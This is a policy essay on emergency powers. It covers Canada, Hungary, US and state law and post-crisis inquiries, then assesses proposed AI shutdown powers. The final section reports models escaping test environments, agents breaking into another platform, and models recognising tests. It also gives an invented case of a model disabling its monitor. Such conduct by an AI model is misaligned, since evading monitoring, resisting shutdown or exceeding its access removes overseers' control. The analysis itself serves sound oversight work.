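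The Act allows such a declaration only if there are reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to the security of Canada, roughly meaning the threat or use of serious violence for political ends. Ordinary laws must also be unable to deal with the situation. Canada's intelligence service had concluded that the protests were not such a threat. Its director still advised Trudeau to use the Act, because he thought the government could interpret "threat to the security of Canada" more broadly.

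A public inquiry and the courts disagreed about whether the government had met the test. The inquiry, which the Act requires after every use, concluded in February 2023 that it had, though the judge who led it said he reached this view reluctantly. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that the measures had violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. He added that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been in their place, without the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026.

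Canada's government used its emergency powers for the purpose it had announced and gave them up after nine days. Its opponents in parliament were free to attack the measures, and did. Its refusal to publish the legal advice it had relied on counts somewhat against it, but the available evidence suggests that ministers, under pressure, misjudged what the law allowed. Freezing people's accounts was still a serious wrong to them.

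Courts can reasonably annul both the Canadian declaration and Yoon's martial law, but only Yoon's martial law calls for removing a leader from office, and motive matters in that decision. Defining abuse as any use of emergency powers that the emergency did not justify would put the two cases in the same category.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This is a relative increase, so if the chance of decline were, for example, 4% in a normal year, it would be 7% in a year with an emergency, and most emergencies would still do democracy no measurable harm.

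About nine in ten of the world's constitutions set out who may declare an emergency and what powers follow, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared what happened after natural disasters. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. The economists had not expected the result about deaths, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. That is possible, but countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or weaker building codes, and these differences are hard to control for fully.

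The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates how democratic countries are, checked pandemic measures for violations of international standards, such as discrimination, emergencies without a time limit and restrictions on the media. Its report on 2020 found major violations in nine democracies, moderate ones in 23, and major or moderate ones in 55 autocracies. About two-thirds of all countries had restricted the media in some way. The violations had little direct effect on the average level of democracy that year. V-Dem classified what governments did, not why they did it, so its counts include both abuse and honest error. The restrictions on journalists are the most suspicious because they do not slow the spread of a virus.

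### Why correlation may mislead

The link that Lührmann and Rooney found between states of emergency and democratic decline could arise in at least three ways. Emergency powers may give leaders the means to weaken democracy. Leaders who already intend to weaken it may declare more emergencies, in which case many of them would have weakened it even without emergency powers. Or a civil war or economic collapse may cause both the emergency and the decline. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or the number of terrorist attacks, but they cannot easily measure leaders' intentions.

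Hungary fits the second explanation quite well. Orbán's majority had rewritten the constitution and filled the Constitutional Court with its own choices before the pandemic. La Placa (2025), in *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a ‘Long Covid’ Effect*, compares Hungary with Turkey and Tunisia, and argues that abuse of pandemic powers hastened a decline already under way in all three. In Tunisia, the president used the health crisis and public anger at the government to suspend parliament and rewrite the constitution. The argument seems plausible, but La Placa chose three countries where democracy was in trouble. A fair test would also need countries in similar trouble that declared no emergency, and there were few of those during the pandemic.

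Limiting emergency powers is still worthwhile even if they mainly speed up an existing democratic decline. Orbán could have passed most of his decrees as laws, but the opposition would have had a chance to question them first. When a leader does not yet control the courts, the months this process adds may decide whether he gains control of them.

### Leaders who were constrained

In *The Bound Executive*, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg (2021) surveyed pandemic responses in more than 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had constrained many national executives. They disputed the common belief that emergencies free leaders from control. Courts often insisted on proper procedure, and some examined whether restrictions on rights were justified. In April 2020, for instance, Israel's Supreme Court held that the security service could not keep tracking infected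 people's phones unless parliament authorized it by law. Malawi's High Court blocked a lockdown that month, partly because the government had made no provision for the poor.

This is good evidence that abuse is not inevitable. It need not conflict with the finding by Vyhnánek and colleagues that constitutional courts hardly ever reviewed pandemic measures strictly. A court can stop a measure that lacks a legal basis, as the Israeli judges did, without deciding whether it would have worked.

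The formal involvement of parliaments and courts can also make controls on a government look stronger than they are. Hungary's parliament voted on every extension of the wartime state of danger, and its Constitutional Court stayed open throughout. From January 2026, the constitution required a two-thirds parliamentary vote before the government could override statutes by decree. Hetzmann (2025), in *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers*, described this change as a significant overhaul. But Orbán's parties had two-thirds of the seats, so they could pass such a vote without the opposition. The government issued the decree that ended the cities' lawsuits a month after the change took effect.

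## Safeguards that do not require judges to measure the risk

Lenient judicial review lets a government act before it has proof of a threat, but it also protects a leader who exaggerates one. As long as judges have to estimate the danger, stricter review prevents more of this abuse but also blocks some measures that would have saved lives.

It helps a little if judges review some subjects more strictly than others. Abiri and Guidi want judges to defer on health measures when a pandemic begins and to become stricter as it continues, but never to defer on changes to elections or limits on political rights. A judge does not need to know how a virus spreads to see that postponing an election keeps the government in office. But many abuses, such as a decree that taxes an unpopular industry, do not involve elections. Other safeguards therefore rely on facts that people can check without knowing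 how great the danger is, such as a date, a vote or a document.

### The cost of rules against abuse

Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, treats rules against the abuse of power as precautions in their own right. They restrict honest governments as well as dishonest ones, so critics can object to them in the same ways as to a precautionary ban on a chemical. Vermeule finds such objections in Alexander Hamilton's arguments of 1787 against a constitutional ban on keeping an army in peacetime:

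- The ban might be futile, because a frightened government would ignore it or interpret it away.
- It might create other dangers, since foreign invaders could seize property in an undefended country.
- It might even increase the danger to liberty, which an invader could destroy as surely as a despot at home.

Some critics also prefer to deal with abuses as they occur instead of restricting power in advance. Vermeule concludes that people writing a constitution should weigh all these risks together and accept some abuse for the sake of useful powers. In *Adrian Vermeule on The Constitution of Risk*, Posner gives the example of an American appeals court that limited the president's power to fill posts while the Senate is in recess. The judges seemed to fear that presidents would bypass the Senate, and ignored the risk that important offices would stay empty.

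The invented month-long restriction shows how such a comparison could work for a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. After a month, 95 of 100 orders turn out to be needless. Suppose that without the clause, leaders would keep ten of those 95 for another eleven months, each causing a loss of 20 units a month. Ending those ten prevents a loss of 2,200 units. Suppose also that a deadlocked parliament lets one of the five necessary orders lapse. The threat then causes a further loss of 400 units, but people avoid the 220 units that the restriction would have caused, so the net loss is 180. The clause is therefore worth having. If the threat were a hundred times larger, the same lapse would cause a net loss of 39,780 units, and the clause would do more harm than good.

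### Declarations and triggers

A leader who can declare an emergency and then use the powers it creates has a reason to declare one. Some constitutions have one person or body declare the emergency and give the powers to another. In the Roman Republic, a consul appointed a dictator, normally someone other than himself, for at most six months. According to *Permanent Emergency* (Johnson, 2026), Germany's constitution provides for four kinds of emergency, each with its own requirements and a role for the legislature. Parliament normally decides whether the country is under armed attack, but if an attack begins and parliament cannot act at once, the declaration takes effect automatically to avoid a fatal delay.

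Separating the decisions achieves little when one party controls both the government and parliament, as in Hungary. A government may also choose a legal route with fewer checks. South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve any state of emergency that lasts longer than 21 days. In March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it a month at a time. It lasted two years. It would be safer to attach the safeguards to particular powers, such as confining people to their homes, whatever the government calls the situation.

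If a law sets a numerical threshold for declaring an emergency, judges can check whether it was met without assessing the risk themselves. Hungary's law on migration emergencies, for example, uses the number of asylum seekers. Hungarian governments renewed that emergency even when the threshold was not met, so a threshold also needs someone willing to enforce it. Numerical thresholds work best for familiar dangers, because lawmakers cannot know the right number for a disease that has not yet emerged. For new dangers, a law could require a written warning from a scientific body that ministers do not control, although a cautious body might issue its warning too late.

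### Reasons, evidence and compensation

Officials who must record their reasons when they act cannot easily invent better ones later. Recording them takes little effort, even in a real emergency. Schwab writes in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that Arizona's governor must give legislators a written report and a briefing before renewing a public health emergency. But officials can copy the last report, as the nearly identical Hungarian extension laws show. A stricter rule would allow each renewal only if officials stated what they had learned since the previous one.

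When officials have a duty to gather evidence, a judge can check whether they ordered a test without deciding how dangerous the substance is. Officials can evade this duty by commissioning a slow study from a friendly institute. Giving independent scientists access to samples and data would make such evasion harder.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004), an essay about terrorism written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, also proposes compensation. If the government has to pay people for their losses, officials have a reason to consider those losses when they decide whether a measure is worthwhile. Compensation can also make a measure work better. For instance, farmers are more likely to report a sick animal if they know the government will pay for the healthy ones it slaughters.

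Compensation is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because ministers pay it with taxpayers' money. It also cannot make up for a banned protest. The cost of compensating everyone for a national lockdown might even make an honest government hesitate too long. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that businesses closed by the first lockdown had no legal right to compensation.

### Sunset clauses

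A sunset clause makes a measure expire unless its supporters act to keep it. Opponents then don't have to win a vote or a court case to end it, and nobody has to prove that the danger has passed.

But legislatures can renew emergencies out of habit. In November 2015, after terrorist attacks in Paris, France declared a twelve-day state of emergency. Parliament kept renewing it until 2017, then put several of the powers into permanent law. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament renews it regularly. Johnson blames such cases mainly on constitutions that regulate the start of emergencies in much more detail than the end, not on a lack of political will. This explanation is only partly convincing, because both countries had deadlines that legislators could have refused to extend.

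### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman would make each renewal harder than the last. The government could act alone only until the legislature could meet, which should take a week or two at most. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, the government would need 60% of the votes for the next two months, 70% for another two, and 80% from then on.

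Suppose that a government holds 55 of the 100 seats in a parliament, everyone votes, and the simple majority lasts for two months.

| Period | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government needs | Members who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| Months 3–4 | 60 | 5 | 41 |
| Months 5–6 | 70 | 15 | 31 |
| From month 7 | 80 | 25 | 21 |

A six-month emergency would require three votes, and at least 15 opposition members would have to support the last one. If a simple majority were enough for the first three months instead, the government would need the support of 60 members for months four and five and 70 for month six. In either case, the opposition could demand evidence, or the repeal of a particular rule, in return for its support.

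On paper, the scheme would have constrained Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, because his two-thirds majority was enough for the 60% vote but not the 70% one. But it was also enough to amend the constitution, so his parties could have abolished the rule, which is the kind of futility Hamilton warned about.

In a real emergency, the scheme could also let 21 members out of 100 end measures after six months that the other 79 thought necessary, or demand unrelated favours for their votes. Ackerman designed it for terrorist attacks, after which he thinks a government mainly has to reassure the public and prevent a second strike, but a pandemic may still require restrictions after a year. South Africa's constitution has a version with lower thresholds, requiring a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

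Frightened legislators may also approve emergency powers too easily. In July 2016, days after a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice, France's National Assembly voted 489 to 26 to extend a state of emergency that had already lasted eight months. That majority would have met Ackerman's highest threshold.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticised talk of leaving the constitution behind in times of grave peril. A ready-made emergency regime does carry that risk, because ministers may use a power more readily if the law already provides it. Ackerman argues that politicians will restrict rights after an attack anyway, to public applause, so it is better to set limits beforehand. He thought a constitutional amendment was hopeless in the United States but that Congress could adopt much of his scheme by statute. Congress had taken a first step in the 1970s with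 the National Emergencies Act, which he thought needed "radical revision".

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring the country's four open national emergencies under control, the oldest of which dated from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, the president must say which statutory powers an emergency will activate, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Act requires both houses to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. It does not define an emergency, so Congress relied on its own power to stop a president who misused the word. Originally, a simple majority in each house could end an emergency without the president's agreement.

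In 1983 the Supreme Court removed the basis for that power. It held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a resolution that it does not send to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, and it now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, whereas Ackerman's scheme would eventually require 80.

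President Donald Trump tested the amended Act in February 2019, when he declared an emergency on the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a wall. Weitzman (2021) cites a poll in which 55% of Americans disapproved of the declaration and 37% approved. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182, and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Under the original Act, the emergency would have ended in March 2019, but it lasted until President Joe Biden ended it in January 2021.

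Other emergencies have lasted much longer. Presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979, and by the early 2020s more than forty were in force at once. Their length shows that annual renewal has become a formality, but it does not prove abuse, because most of them support economic sanctions, many of which Congress favours. Despite the six-month rule, neither house voted on ending any emergency until 2019. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with Biden's signature, a month before he had planned to end it himself.

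A congressional majority that supports the president can also avoid a vote. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee fifteen calendar days to report on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025, the House adopted a rule that the rest of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against an emergency Trump had declared in February to justify tariffs.

Schmidt and Kimbrell's *Unlawful Actions for Good* mentions two bills that would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Both passed committees in the Congress of 2023–24 but did not become law. The 30-day rule would restore most of what Congress lost in 1983 without conflicting with *Chadha*, because the emergency would lapse if Congress did nothing and the president would have no resolution to veto.

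### How far American states went after COVID-19

Many American state legislatures have adopted short deadlines. Schwab counts fifteen states that reduced their governors' emergency powers by law, and adds Michigan, where the highest court struck down a 1945 emergency statute. An emergency now ends after 21 days in Montana, 30 in Kentucky and 90 in Ohio unless the legislature extends it.

Pennsylvania's legislature tried to end the governor's Covid-19 emergency with a resolution that it did not send to him. The state's highest court rejected the resolution in 2020, for much the same reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Chadha*. The legislature then proposed a constitutional amendment, which voters approved by about 52% to 48% in May 2021. The amendment limited emergencies to 21 days unless the legislature approved an extension, and it let the legislature end them without the governor's signature.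 The legislature soon used this power to end the Covid-19 emergency.

Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks states with such laws sacrifice their ability to respond to future disasters because of a disagreement about the last one. Forty states have part-time legislatures. He imagines a Montana wildfire still spreading when the 21 days run out, while the legislature, which includes many ranchers and business owners, cannot gather enough members to vote. A lapse could also delay federal disaster aid, which in practice depends on an active state declaration.

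He also argues that gerrymandered legislatures overruled governors who represented the majority. This does not fit Ohio well, since by his own figures Republicans won 55% of the vote there in 2020, and the governor whose veto they overrode was also a Republican. His argument about timing is stronger, but he acknowledges that research has yet to test whether the new laws have made emergency responses worse.

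Schwab accepts limits of 60 to 90 days if extensions are easy. He also suggests four other checks:

- The legislature meets automatically if an emergency lasts more than, for example, 30 or 60 days.
- The governor reports regularly on why the emergency continues.
- Legislators can cancel a single order, such as a business closure, without ending the whole emergency.
- Voters decide whether to continue an emergency that has lasted, for example, six months.

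Letting legislators cancel single orders is probably the most useful of these, because they could remove an abusive rule without cutting off disaster aid. But where a state's constitution lets the governor veto the cancellation, this power would have the same weakness as the National Emergencies Act.

### Whether politics works better than law

Eric Posner and Vermeule, in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), argue that politics constrains American presidents better than law does, because legislators are slow and poorly informed and judges are afraid to block a measure that might be needed. Vermeule notes that even when a legal doctrine requires clear statutory authority for emergency action, judges have often found that authority in vague statutes. But presidents still need votes and public trust, and they sometimes accept outside scrutiny voluntarily because people would not otherwise believe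 them.

The history of the National Emergencies Act supports the first half of this argument. The border emergency is evidence against the second half, since Trump kept it in force for nearly two years even though most Americans opposed it. Political pressure is also weakest when a leader uses emergency powers to silence critics. And courts sometimes stop a president, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026.

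Law and politics can also reinforce each other. South Korea's legislators needed political courage to vote against martial law in 2024, but their vote mattered because the constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all members demands it. Under the American rule, he could have vetoed their resolution.

### Emergency powers for good ends

Most safeguards assume that emergency measures should be temporary and return a country to normal. Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, defend some measures that change a country permanently. They would allow such a measure only if it has broad agreement across parties and institutions and does not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups. These tests would replace proportionality, though time limits would remain. Of the three American cases they examine in detail, President George W. Bush's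 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, while Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt fail.

A judge could apply the agreement test by looking at who supported the measure, without measuring the danger. Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work for the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation, reply that a crisis can create a false consensus, because frightened people support measures they would normally reject and opponents stay silent. They also find the test too flexible. Chachko and Linos count the rescue of the carmakers as a case of broad agreement because Bush and the Democratic leaders supported it, even though many Republicans opposed it and the Senate had voted down a rescue.

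Chachko and Linos rely on the non-discrimination test to catch a consensus based on fear. It might have caught some of the French measures after 2015, which parliament overwhelmingly supported but which, according to Johnson, fell disproportionately on Muslims. But it would not catch a foolish measure that burdened everyone equally. Schmidt and Kimbrell are also right that a time limit does not suit a measure intended to be permanent. A second vote several months later would test agreement better, because some of the fear would have faded.

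### Inquiries after the emergency

An inquiry can examine evidence that nobody had during the emergency. Marika Ericson (Nordic Journal of European Law, 2025) studied five Swedish inquiries into three emergencies: suspected foreign submarines in the 1980s and 1990s, the Asian tsunami of 2004, and Covid-19. She found that the inquiries concentrated on improving the system rather than punishing individuals. They sometimes criticised ministers and senior officials, but this did not lead to formal proceedings.

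The inquiry into the tsunami, which killed more than 500 Swedes, had the clearest results. It found that the government had no proper crisis organisation and recommended a permanent crisis unit under the prime minister's office, which the government created.

The Swedish submarine inquiries show how much the choice of members and evidence can matter. In 1983 a commission of politicians, advised by military experts, concluded that the intruders were mainly from the Soviet bloc, and Sweden protested to Moscow. In 1995 a commission mostly of academics found that the evidence could not establish the submarines' nationality. By then, the armed forces had admitted that some supposed submarine noises came from swimming minks. A third inquiry in 2001 criticised ministers for accusing the Soviet Union without complete evidence.

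Ericson also found that the inquiries kept identifying the same faults, such as poor cooperation between authorities. The Covid-19 commission's final report, published on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, received little attention. When Ericson wrote, no bill had come directly from the commission's recommendations. Such inquiries work better against honest errors than against deliberate abuse, because a leader who wants to stay in power has little to fear from advice on organisation. They would achieve more if the law required an inquiry after every emergency, protected the documents it would need, and gave the government a deadline to answer each recommendation.

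## Proposed powers to shut down AI systems

A shutdown order is a government order to suspend or restrict an AI system immediately. In the second half of 2026, American politicians of both parties proposed powers to issue such orders, and the European Commission gained enforceable powers to take AI models off the EU market. Officials who use these powers will find evidence harder to get than it was in the pandemic. Scientists all over the world could study the coronavirus, but most of the evidence about an AI model belongs to the company that sells it.

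### What evidence of danger looks like

Officials can learn about a dangerous model from incidents, from tests and from its developer's own reports.

An incident is usually the most convincing evidence because it has actually happened. The Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state's September *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also mentions apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products.

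But an incident shows only what one version of a model did with particular tools and permissions. The number of known incidents also depends on how closely developers monitor their models, so a safer developer can have more incidents on record than a careless one.

Tests can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Evaluators may ask a model to help with a cyberattack, or give it a job in a simulated office and see whether it breaks the rules to finish the work. A short test can miss abilities that users later discover with better tools. It can also exaggerate the danger, since a model may do something in an obviously staged scene that it would not do in real use.

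Models that recognise tests make both problems worse. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time if shown one of each, compared with about 92% for people.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 80% of tests and switches off the software monitoring it in 2.8% of all test runs. It could be a dangerous model that behaves better when it detects a test, switching off the monitor in 10% of real tasks and tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%). Or it could be a harmless model that plays along with scenes it recognises as staged, switching off the monitor in 3.5% of those and never otherwise (0.8 × 3.5% = 2.8%). The testers would see the same figure in both cases, and running the same test another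 thousand times would not help them tell which model they have.

The developer knows more about the model than anyone else but also stands to lose from a shutdown. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the models could do (ARI, 2026). The second complaint is an exaggeration, since developers publish long safety reports and let some outsiders test their models, though the companies mostly decide what those outsiders may see.

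### The evidence dilemma

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret, so governments may act too early or too late. The invented example of a month-long restriction posed much the same problem, but an AI developer may replace a model before researchers have finished studying it. The report also noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

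Researchers disagree about how much evidence AI policy should require. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for policy based on a better scientific understanding of the risks, including how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay. They gave the example of tobacco companies, which held off regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled.

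The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because both want rules that make developers produce evidence. Casper and his co-authors have the better argument about such rules, since a duty to report incidents costs little even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Their argument supports a shutdown less well, because a shutdown is expensive whether or not the danger is real.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he revived the idea of a "kill switch". Changing his mind was a reasonable response to new evidence, but it means that California is designing its emergency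 power after the incidents have begun.

### California's recommendations

In November, California's Government Operations Agency published a report on AI safety, with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor's summary, companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

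Under this scheme, a shutdown order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviews it. A company could contest other corrective orders before they take effect. The distinction is sensible because a delay of several weeks could defeat the purpose of a shutdown, but seldom that of a repair. However, it also gives officials a reason to call a repair an emergency, since the company then can't object first. The law would therefore need to define precisely what triggers the emergency power.

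The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will almost certainly decide whether to sign such a law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill, H.R. 9917, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), they did so days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

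The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after any of these events:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
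- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second of the four events requires actual harm, so the power is largely precautionary. But the events count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". If a model hid from its monitor in a test, the Secretary could not act, however convincing the result. This exclusion has a good reason, because companies would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests if a bad result could close a product. But it also forces the government to wait for an incident in the real world, and lawyers could argue for months about whether a model that escapes from a test and attacks another company has acted "outside" testing. It would be better to let a test result justify a short, mild restriction, and to reduce the penalties for companies that report bad results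 promptly.

In other respects the trigger is too broad. Read literally, it could cover an AI travel agent that collects bonus points when the customer asked for the cheapest fare. The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a shutdown here, but a tighter trigger would exclude such events without relying on proportionality.

The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up's first product would be exempt, and so, it seems, would a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year and could extend them to cover such products and models.

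A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. It also gives the company no later chance to challenge the order with new evidence. The Secretary must send Congress a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

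Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Another House bill from July 2026 avoids several of these problems. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The power also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

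The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

This is close to the rule, suggested by world trade law, that a government should need better evidence at each renewal. Its weakness is that officials could copy the "fresh finding" from the previous one, as they did in Hungary. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop a government from choosing a legal route with fewer checks, unless it gave a different reason for the restriction.

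The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also give officials evidence sooner. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation and show it unredacted records. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The arrangement resembles financial auditing and has the same flaw, which is that the company being assessed chooses its assessor. Congress had not passed this bill either.

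### Plans without a bill

On 19 November 2026, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would give the government "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also set civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the bill's text. Until they publish it, nobody can tell whether a test result could count as an immediate danger.

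Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would shift some of the burden of producing evidence to developers, though less than European pesticide law does.

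In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called for risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

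Blocking a training run has an advantage over shutting down a finished model, since no customers depend on the new model yet. But officials would have to judge the danger of a model that does not exist. Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would regulate, so he has both expertise and a stake in the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

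### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is the only law among these measures. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

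The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale. For a request to restrict or withdraw the model, the same article requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. This wording is odd because, read literally, it sets a clearer evidence threshold for the milder measure. The EU's courts would probably require at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because the Commission must act proportionately in any case.

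The Commission must normally hear the developer before acting, but in urgent cases it can act immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

| Power and status | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's report (recommendation) | Emergency | The state | For legislation to set | By a court, with the order in force | For legislation to set |
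| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing, then federal courts | Up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations |
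| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Serious and immediate danger | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Civil penalties |
| Amodei's plan (essay) | Risky training | The government | For legislation to set | For legislation to set | For legislation to set |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No fixed limit | Hearing, then EU courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

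A fixed daily penalty may not be enough to make a developer obey a shutdown order. A developer that earned $100 million a day from a model would lose less by paying a daily penalty of $20 million than by shutting the model down. The EU's percentage-based fine grows with the company, but a single fine could still cost less than withdrawing the model for a long time.

### An invented case: day 1

Suppose a company tests a model that millions of people already use. In 14 of 500 runs (2.8%), the model switches off the software monitoring it. As in the earlier calculation, the model may be dangerous or just playing along with the test. The company reports the result, and the government orders a complete shutdown that evening.

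Officials also considered a milder measure, blocking autonomous tasks. The model could still answer questions but not run commands or use other software on its own. A serious incident would cause losses of $20 billion, and experts put the chance of one in the next month at between 1% and 20%.

| Option | Cost for 30 days | Share of the loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shutdown | $1.5 billion | 90% | 8.3% |
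| Block on autonomous tasks | $0.3 billion | 75% | 2% |

The shutdown does not prevent the whole loss because some customers would move to rival models, which might have the same fault.

The evidence meets a low threshold, such as the one in EU food law, because someone has examined the available information and identified a possible harm. It would probably not satisfy a court that followed the American *Benzene* opinion, because nobody can show that a significant risk is more likely than not. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could not issue the order, because the event happened in a test.

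Under ordinary proportionality, the shutdown probably fails at the necessity step. The government has to show that the block would not work as well, and the 75% in the table is only an estimate. Precautionary review gives the opposite result, because nobody can show that the block is very likely to be as effective. (American courts do not normally use either test, but a judge anywhere would face the same doubts.)

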